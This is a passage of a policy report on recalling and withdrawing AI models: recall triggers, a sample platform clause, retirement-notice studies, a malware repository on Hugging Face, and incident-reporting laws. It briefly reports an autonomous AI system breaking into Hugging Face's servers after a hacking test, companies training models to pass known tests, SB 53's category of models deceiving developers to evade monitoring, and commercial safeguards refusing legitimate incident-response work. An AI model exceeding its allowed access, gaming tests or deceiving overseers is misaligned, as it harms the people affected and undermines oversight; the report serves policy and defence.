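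Unlawful content takes longer to prove, because a reviewer has to confirm that the person complaining is the one shown and may have to run the model. Unlawful training data is much harder to prove. The Partnership on AI recommends that developers compare their training images with databases of hashes of known child abuse images, and a developer could be asked to show the results. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images. LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but models already trained on the original stayed in circulation. A recall clause therefore has to specify whether a model can be recalled because it was trained on unlawful data, or only if it can reproduce that data.

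The trigger for a dangerous capability is a test score. Specialists have to run the test, and the clause has to name the test and the score. It should also specify whether the model's score is judged on its own or against models already available. Anthropic objected to the suspension of Fable 5 partly because other models could do the same thing. Recalling one model achieves little in that situation, but if every developer could use the argument, no model would ever trigger a recall.

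A safeguard failure is easy to confirm on a hosted service, because the platform can repeat the request that got through. For downloadable weights, the clause has to limit which attacks count. Some evaluators fine-tune a model to make it behave as badly as possible, which the Partnership on AI mentions as a way of testing models before release. If that method could trigger a recall, nearly every capable open model would be subject to recall as soon as it was released. It makes more sense to test the unmodified model with plain requests, as AI Forensics did with image editors.

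Observed harm is the most convincing evidence, but it comes later than other evidence. It can also be hard to trace, since a fake nude picture can't be linked to the model that made it unless the uploader named the model or a provider kept logs. The number of cases needed to justify a recall depends on the harm. One confirmed complaint should be enough to remove an adapter that reproduces a private person's face, but one bad answer from a chatbot with a million users shows very little about how often the chatbot gives such answers.

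Some companies already publish conditions of these kinds. Hugging Face's content policy defines what content is prohibited, but not when the platform moves from one measure to the next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set capability thresholds, which mostly determine the safeguards a model needs before the company continues to develop or release it. The most precise published rules cover ordinary retirement, for which the large developers promise fixed notice periods.

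### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A trigger based on a test assumes that the tested model and the model in service are the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can confirm this. It scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, and seven companies that host other developers' models on four. All nine developers used dated or versioned names, and seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while replacing the model behind it in ten documented releases.

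One researcher did the scoring from public documents and ordinary access, and the other audited the evidence. The results measure what companies disclose, so they do not show that any company secretly served a less safe model. But given these results, a regulator that tests a service in June cannot assume that its findings apply to the model in the company's March report. Six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testers, who might otherwise be the first to discover that a trigger has been met.

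This problem is smaller for open models, because a platform can record the hash of the file that failed. Hosting services could offer something similar, since Replicate, one of the seven, identifies every deployed version by a hash of its contents.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for checking a model again after its release. A jump in ability, a marked change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability would require a full new evaluation. If the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted too far, the company would have to update its documentation. The company would also have to disclose a change to a surrounding part, such as a filter or the standing instructions, within a set time. They don't set numerical thresholds because any threshold depends on a choice about which behaviour matters. Their scheme covers hosted services but not open models, which they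 leave to future work.

A platform could apply the idea to its Spaces. If an author changes the code or swaps the model, the platform could automatically rerun the test that the Space passed earlier.

### A sample clause for a platform

The following clause covers image tools that a platform runs for its visitors. The numbers are only suggestions.

> 1. **Trigger.** We act if an image tool on our site, given a photograph of a clothed adult and a plain request to undress that person, returns a nude picture with the same face.
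> 2. **Evidence.** A reviewer makes ten attempts with AI-generated photographs of people who do not exist. We act if at least two succeed.
> 3. **Decision.** The safety lead on duty decides. Sales and partnership staff have no part in the decision.
> 4. **Deadline.** We test within 24 hours of a report and, if the tool fails, act within four hours of the test.
> 5. **Measures.** We switch the tool off. If the uploader advertises the model for undressing people, we also remove its files and block exact copies. Otherwise the files stay available with a warning.
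> 6. **Notice.** We tell the uploader why we acted. We publish the model's name, version, hash and known derivatives so that application providers can check their products.
> 7. **Appeal.** The uploader can appeal for six months. Someone who had no part in the first decision answers within seven days. The tool stays off in the meantime.
> 8. **Return.** The tool can return once it has refused or blocked 100 varied requests in a row.

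The standard of evidence determines how many bad tools the platform catches. A tool that complies with half of all requests would fail the ten-attempt test 99 per cent of the time, but one that complies with a fifth would fail 62 per cent of the time, and one that complies with a twentieth only 9 per cent. With 50 attempts, the platform would catch the tool that complies with a twentieth of requests 72 per cent of the time. The test for return is deliberately stricter, because a tool that still complied with 3 per cent of requests would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

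These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a tool may always refuse one wording and always accept another, so varying the requests helps more than repeating the same one.

The clause treats switching off a tool differently from removing files because file removal is harder to undo. If the platform switches off a harmless image editor by mistake, its author loses a few days of visitors. The clause would keep a general image model's files online even after a failed test, which many people will find too lenient. A platform that agrees with them could gate the files until the developer publishes a safer version.

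### When a recall is worth its cost

A recall also harms people who depend on the model for legitimate purposes. A simple rule compares the two sides. Recall the model when

p × H × r > C

Here p is the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, H is its size, r is the reach of the recall, meaning the share of the model's use that it ends, and C is the cost to the people who depend on the model. Dividing both sides by H × r gives the lowest probability that justifies a recall:

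p > C / (H × r)

Suppose a serious failure would cause $50 million of harm, and a recall would cost dependents $2 million. With a reach of 0.64, the recall would prevent $32 million of harm on average if the failure were certain. The threshold is therefore 2 / 32, or 6.25 per cent. With a reach of 0.2, the recall would prevent only $10 million, and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

| Harm | Cost to dependents | Reach | Recall if the probability exceeds |
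|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | 0.64 | 6.25% |
| $50 million | $2 million | 0.2 | 20% |
| $50 million | $2 million | 0.04 | 100%, so never |

Under this rule, awkwardly, the harder a model is to recall, the more certain the harm has to be before a recall is worth trying.

The second row also assumes that the cost stays at $2 million when the reach falls, but a recall that ends less use should normally disrupt fewer dependents too. If the cost fell in proportion, to $625,000, the threshold would still be 6.25 per cent. The higher threshold is right when most abusers run the model at home, so r should be the share of the *harm* that the recall would end.

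The rule can also be used to compare a recall with a milder measure. Suppose a filter would prevent 80 per cent of the harm that the first recall would prevent, and cost users $200,000. The filter would be worth adding at any probability above 0.8 per cent. With the filter in place, a full recall would prevent at most a further $6.4 million of harm, at an extra cost of $1.8 million, so it would be worthwhile only above about 28 per cent. Anyone who compared the recall only with doing nothing would set the threshold far too low and recall the model too often.

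Nobody can reliably estimate p for a new kind of harm, and putting a dollar value on a fake nude picture of a teenager is worse than guesswork. The rule also adds up different people's costs and harms as if it did not matter who bears them. If thousands of hobbyists each lose a little convenience, their total loss could exceed the harm to one woman, but that would not make it fair to leave up an adapter of her face. Platforms should prohibit unlawful content of this kind outright, without doing the calculation.

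The rule also doesn't account for substitutes. If abusers can switch to an equally capable model the same day, the recall prevents much less than H × r. Because of these gaps, the rule is a poor way to decide urgent cases, but it is reasonable for setting triggers in advance, when staff have time to debate the numbers and see which ones change the decision.

### Fixed conditions or discretion

The main argument for setting the conditions in advance is speed. A reviewer with the sample clause could switch off an undressing tool within about a day of the first complaint, without asking the chief executive. With set conditions, developers also know what they have to avoid, and application providers can plan for losing a model because they know what would cause it.

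Conditions set in advance also make it harder for a company to give in to commercial pressure. A popular model attracts visitors, and its developer may be an important customer or the platform's owner, as Nvidia would be of Hugging Face. Staff with discretion can always find a reason to wait another week. If the trigger and deadline are published, they have to break a public rule to wait, and outsiders can notice.

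The strongest argument for discretion is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Hugging Face had no content policy when GPT-4chan appeared, and a policy written a month earlier would probably not have mentioned a model trained on a hate forum. Fixed rules can also lead to bad removals, because a reviewer who applies them mechanically cannot make an exception for satire. Abraham and Bucknall add that companies may train their models to pass tests they know in advance while other behaviour gets worse. They suggest changing the tests regularly or sharing secret tests only with trusted outsiders, but secret tests make the rules less predictable.

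A company can also rewrite its own promises. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a serious argument behind it, since a company that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. But competitors were always likely to be close when the pledge became hard to keep, so the new condition excuses Anthropic when the pledge would have mattered most. Four months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, and the company could not rewrite that order as it had rewritten its own policy.

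A platform can keep to a recall clause more easily than a developer can keep a promise to pause. Hugging Face loses almost nothing by switching off one of two million Spaces, so it has little reason to abandon the rule for an obscure tool. The pressure to abandon it will come with the few models that bring in much of the traffic. For those, the platform could promise that changes to the clause take effect only after, say, 90 days and never apply to cases already under review.

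Platforms can also use fixed conditions for some steps and discretion for others. A fixed trigger is best for switching off a service, which is quick and reversible, so mistakes do little harm. People should decide whether to delete files permanently or ban an account. For harms that nobody foresaw, the platform could let its safety lead suspend a model for up to 14 days, with published reasons. The suspension would then end unless a second person renewed it.

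### Emergency recall and retirement on notice

A developer that retires a model can give notice, because nothing bad happens if the old model runs for a few more months. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, summarises what the three largest American providers promise:

| Provider | Generally available models | Preview models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised versions | As little as two weeks |
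| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Not stated separately |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date | At least two weeks |

Even two weeks is too long if a tool is producing thousands of abusive pictures. But retirements are the best evidence of how a sudden shutdown harms the people who depend on a model. Kim searched GitHub for code changes in which developers replaced a retired model from one of these companies. He found 5,139 that matched an official retirement, 3,933 of them involving models already switched off. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62 per cent to be genuine replacements, so he weighted his results to correct for the rest.

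By his estimate, developers made 82 per cent of the replacements after the model had stopped working. The median replacement came 39 days after the shutdown. But of the genuine late replacements, the checkers classed only 40 per cent as repairs, and 45 per cent as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. That suggests about a third of all the replacements repaired something after the shutdown. In about 8 per cent of the genuine cases the program failed silently. For example, one program for recognising dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

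Longer notice seems to help. Developers who had 60 to 114 days' notice to replace Anthropic's models were late in 89 per cent of cases. Those who had a year's notice to replace OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface, were late in 13 per cent. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late replacement by roughly 60 per cent.

The 13 per cent is probably too low. OpenAI switched off the Assistants API on 26 August 2026 and Kim collected his data in September, so late repairs had only about a month to appear. In the whole sample, only 27 per cent of late replacements came within a month of the shutdown. If the same pattern held for the Assistants API, the eventual share of late replacements would be over a third. Six months' notice did not reliably work either, since 97 per cent of replacements for one of OpenAI's preview models came late despite 183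 days' notice. The study also covers only public code on GitHub and misses developers who never replaced the model.

An emergency recall gives no notice, so a company should expect most applications that use the model to fail, some of them without anyone realising. A useful error message can reduce the damage. Kim found cases in which developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, partly because the warning email went to a contractor who had opened the account. He recommends putting warnings in the service's responses, which reach the running program. In a recall, the response could include a statement that the model is unsafe, a link to the notice and the name of a substitute. NIST recommends backup systems for the same reason. However, only about 3 per cent of the replacements Kim studied were in programs already built to switch between models, and their developers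 were late about as often as others.

Copies hosted by other companies should also be handled differently in a recall than in a retirement. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For a model from the developer Cohere, the gap was 338 days. Such a gap gives customers extra time when a model is retired, but in a recall people could use a dangerous model for months after its developer had switched it off. The developer's contracts therefore need to require partners to stop offering the model at the same time.

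### What users asked for when GPT-4o ended

People who depend on a model lose more than working hours when it is withdrawn. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Many users had already protested when the company briefly removed the model the previous August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them by the reasons people gave and the demands they made.

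People gave a reason for keeping the model in 22,879 posts. They mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it in 37 per cent of these, and argued that no replacement was equivalent in 28 per cent. People made a demand in 27,560 posts. In 46 per cent of these they wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they asked for access. They wanted a fairer transition, such as longer notice, in about 12 per cent, and compensation or another specific remedy in only 1 per cent.

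The counts describe posts by committed campaigners, who wrote almost ten each on average, so they do not measure what ordinary ChatGPT users wanted. Wu also checked the sorting only for the reasons, not the demands, by having five models and one person go over 200 posts. The person and the models agreed moderately to well on most of the categories. Even if the shares are off by several points, many of these users clearly wanted an explanation as well as their model back.

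A company can explain a recall as easily as a retirement. Losing a model they are attached to is a real loss for users, and in an ordinary retirement it is a good reason to give long notice or keep the old version available. It should count for much less in a recall, because users who trust a model deeply may be the people most at risk if it gives harmful advice. OpenAI cited less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. According to Kim, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. A company could also preserve a recalled model's weights, which would keep the evidence and leave a return possible without letting anyone use the model in the meantime.

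### What remains after a withdrawal

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of damage that can outlast an AI system: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost human skills, contaminated records, working habits built around the system, and continuing harm to the people it treated badly. The paper is conceptual and measures none of these. It relies on two cases, one much better documented than the other.

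Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool for scoring job applicants that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company dropped the project, but nobody has published evidence on whether the tool changed how its recruiters judge people, as Frimpong acknowledges. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. As a further consequence, child protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Officials and strict benefit rules also caused much of this harm, and most of the work of repairing it remained after the authority switched off the algorithm.

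Frimpong proposes a protocol that begins before the shutdown, with written trigger criteria and a signed authorisation. The organisation then preserves the system's outputs and logs, looks for contaminated data, gives affected people a way to seek redress, and names an officer responsible for the remaining risk. A hosting platform could use a shorter version, because after it removes an adapter that depicts a real woman, someone still has to take down the sample pictures, tell her which other sites had the file, and answer her when a copy appears.

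He doubts that organisations will do this voluntarily, because the protocol asks them to write down evidence that others could use against them. He thinks it needs pressure from regulators or large customers, as well as some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation. A bank or hospital that buys an AI service could likewise insist on a recall clause that sets the trigger, the deadline and the named officer, which the supplier could not then drop without the customer's consent.

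## Responding to an incident

A recall clause applies once somebody has shown that a model meets the clause's conditions, but most incidents start earlier, with a complaint that may be wrong. A company needs an incident response policy for those first hours, a written plan for noticing, containing, reporting and learning from harm that a model causes or attacks on it. Staff follow this plan while the facts are unclear, and use the decommissioning policy to decide whether they must withdraw the model.

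Suppose three people tell a platform on a Saturday night that an image model they downloaded stole their passwords. The files may contain malware, or the malware may have come from somewhere else. Under the response policy, the person on duty hides the page, keeps a copy of the files and calls a security engineer. If the engineer finds nothing, the platform restores the page on Sunday and doesn't need the decommissioning policy. If the files do contain malware, they meet a recall trigger and the platform removes them.

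O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe incident response at length for developers of the most capable models.

### Four phases and five measures

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their plan from cybersecurity. It has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out which harms are plausible, sets triggers, decides who may act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model goes offline.
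2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and sort real incidents from false alarms.
3. **Execution.** Staff alert authorities and partners, contain the harm, and then repair the cause.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The company decides whether the model can return, informs and perhaps compensates customers, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

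Containing an incident and repairing its cause are separate jobs. If a customer uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account, unless the customer has already sent the design to others. Even then, retraining the model can stop the next person from using it the same way.

One of the framework's hypothetical cases shows why the plan has to settle who may act. A model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night, and an automatic limit cuts off access for almost everyone when too many answers go wrong. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the plan and shuts the model down completely without asking anyone. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend who should hold this power in general, but they mention that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

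During execution, the developer can choose from five kinds of measure and combine them. The framework covers only models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. A platform can still use some version of each:

| Measure | What a developer can do through its interface | What a platform can do about files it hosts |
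|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some customers, or admit only approved ones | Gate the page or suspend the uploader |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Cap downloads, which does little once one copy is out |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, or switch off fine-tuning | Nothing, except where it also runs the model |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or block access to outside tools | Change its terms, without seeing whether people keep to them |
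| Shut down | Take the model off the market, or cut the power to its servers | Delete the page and block exact copies |

A platform that runs the model for visitors can do nearly everything in the middle column.

### What changes on a hosting platform

A developer prepares for incidents involving a few models that it knows well. A platform cannot do that for three million models, but it can prepare for types of incident, such as malware, an abusive adapter, a dangerous fault in a popular model, and an attack on the platform itself. For each type, it can name the person on duty and the first step. Hiding a page is easy to undo, so the platform could follow Toyota's example and let anyone on the safety team do it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write possible shutdowns and backup plans into their terms with customers, but many people who download a model have no such agreement with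 the platform.

Monitoring is the part of incident response most weakened when a platform hosts a model but doesn't run it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers check prompts and answers, repeat their safety tests after release, and follow user reports and the news. A platform can check prompts and answers only for models it runs. For other models, it relies mostly on outsiders to notice harm.

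False alarms can also overwhelm a platform. If users add about 2,000 models a day, roughly the rate at which Hugging Face grew in 2026, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce 20 false alarms daily. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff start to ignore alerts when most of them are false, and recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe measures. A platform could therefore automatically hide a flagged file for a few hours until a person reviews it.

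In the execution phase, the platform can stop further downloads within minutes. It usually cannot repair the cause, because only the developer or another derivative maker can retrain the model. An exception is when an attacker has altered good files. Hugging Face stores each model's version history, so the platform or the developer can restore the earlier version, and programs that fetch the model will keep working.

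In the last phase, O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers warn safety-critical customers, such as makers of mental health apps, before individual subscribers. But a hosting platform does not know which downloader runs a hospital service. It can write to people who downloaded the files while logged in, people it approved for a gated model, and developers who declared that their models derive from the affected one. It can reach everyone else only through a public notice.

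Cloud companies may be able to find and stop a harmful service that neither the developer nor the platform knows about. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI, including use of open models, runs on rented data centres. The companies that own these data centres know who rents the machines and can switch them off. Cloud companies could not stop someone running an adapter on a home computer.

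### The fake OpenAI repository

In spring 2026 a repository on Hugging Face posed as a new OpenAI model. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake and describes it in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The events ran as follows:

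- **24 April.** Another account uploads six repositories, most of them named after well-known models. They contain a malicious script nearly identical to the one in the later fake.
- **7 May.** The fake, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, is the top trending repository on Hugging Face. It has reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Its description is an almost exact copy of OpenAI's, except that it tells users to run a script, which installs a password-stealing program on Windows computers.
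- **7 May, afternoon.** HiddenLayer reports the repository to Hugging Face and publishes a warning while the page is still up.
- **8 May, 4:14 a.m. Pacific time.** By HiddenLayer's last update, Hugging Face has confirmed a breach of its terms and removed the repository.

The 18 hours therefore measure how quickly the counts rose. The exact time of removal is not public, but Hugging Face seems to have acted within a day of the report.

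HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts "almost certainly artificially inflated", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats this judgement. The evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that a program could easily generate, such as a first and last name followed by digits. HiddenLayer offers no such breakdown for the downloads, but their rate is hard to believe, at more than 13,000 an hour, about 16 times the rate for FLUX.1 dev.

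The number of victims is unknown but probably far smaller than the 244,000 downloads. The program could harm only people who ran the script on Windows, and many of the downloads were probably automated. Hugging Face could make a better estimate from its logs but does not appear to have published one.

Hugging Face's ranking helped the attackers because a repository at the top of the trending list looks trustworthy. The platform could see the odd account names before anyone outside had examined the files. It could have kept the page off the list until someone had read the script, without having to prove that it was malware. Searching for the web address in the April script would also have found the fake, since both scripts fetched their commands from the same address. Comparing hashes would have failed because the scripts differed.

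Removing the page did not help people who had already run the files. HiddenLayer published advice for them and improved it as its researchers learned more. In the afternoon, it told them to disconnect the computer from sensitive networks, change their passwords and run a full scan. By the next morning, it recommended wiping the computer rather than cleaning it, not logging in to anything from it beforehand, and moving any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. The first advice was incomplete, but following it at once was much safer than waiting for the final version.

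HiddenLayer mentions no message from Hugging Face to the people who had downloaded the files, and there seems to be no public record of one. Hugging Face must have known who some of them were, since its logs can count downloads per user. An email to those accounts would have been the closest thing to a recall, and nearly all recipients would have wanted to comply.

### Why defenders may need an open model

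Two months later, an autonomous AI system broke into some of Hugging Face's own internal servers. Staff wanted a language model to help them analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent the records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) notes that the company did not name the provider.

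Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. By its account, its staff did in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. It advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its complaint is also plausible, because records of an attack contain the kind of commands that such safeguards are meant to stop. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own* attributes the problem to the provider having no way to confirm that the records came from Hugging Face's own servers. OpenMined, a non-profit, promotes its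 own technology for proving this. A simpler remedy would be for providers to approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with its partners for Mythos 5.

The episode also complicates recalls. If a platform removed a model like GLM-5.2 because it could help hackers, anyone who had saved a copy would keep it, but a defender who first needed it during an incident could no longer download it from the platform. When a model is also useful for defense, the platform could replace its public page with gated access for known security teams instead of deleting it.

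### Who has to report an incident

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. They mostly concern the largest models:

| Rule | Who reports | How fast | Does it cover a platform that only hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers of such models that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
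| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, but it may report voluntarily |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | No |

Developers sign the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenMined notes that the AI Act applies to both open and hosted models, and that its exemptions for open models end once a model presents systemic risk. The developer of a very large open model therefore has the same duty to report as OpenAI but sees much less of what happens when people use its model.

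SB 53 is the clearest about what counts. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
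- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out almost every incident described so far. An adapter that reproduces a schoolgirl's face is not a critical safety incident, and neither is a fake repository that steals passwords. Even the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility, but nobody was injured and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the model had deceived the company in the way the fourth definition requires, which is open to argument because the attack began in a test of hacking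 skills.

A platform that stores models falls outside all four rules because it has trained none of them. It can still file a report in California, where the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) offers a form for the public as well as developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Other laws require platforms to report some things, though none was written for AI. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or the courts. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. If an attack on a platform exposes Europeans' personal data, the company normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. A platform's response policy should list these duties next to the contact details, because staff will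 not have time to look them up.

California's new incident reports will do little to warn anyone else. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the state may remove trade secrets even from the versions it sends to lawmakers (CalMatters, 2025). The emergency services office must send the legislature its first yearly summary on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Without a legal duty, few companies report regularly. A study cited by the Mountain View Voice found that only three of 13 did.

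### How warnings should travel

A developer, a platform and an application provider each see only part of an incident. For example, on 16 July Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing which model had attacked it. OpenAI had that information, and announced its model's role five days later.

How widely and how soon to share a warning depends on the harm. If files contain malware, whoever finds it should publish at once, as HiddenLayer did, because everyone who has the files wants to know. If a popular model has a fault that strangers could exploit, the finder should first tell the companies that run it, so they can add a filter before the public learns of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this practice, which security researchers call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. People who run an open model at home can't be warned privately, since nobody knows who they are,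 which is a reason to keep the private period short, perhaps a few days.

When an adapter depicts a private person, the platform should handle the incident privately, because a public notice naming the adapter would help people find it. The platform should tell that person, if it can identify them, and send the file's hash directly to other platforms.

Developers already have a channel for warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and finds the agreement's operating details unclear. The agreement covers national security and public safety, so it probably doesn't cover a fake repository or an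 abusive adapter.

Hosting platforms could set up a joint centre for exchanging information about attacks, as competing banks have done. Each member of the banks' centre that shares what it has seen learns what the others have seen. If Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai had such a centre, one of them could send the others the hash and web address from a malicious script on the day it found them. Application providers could subscribe too, and check each warning against their model inventories.
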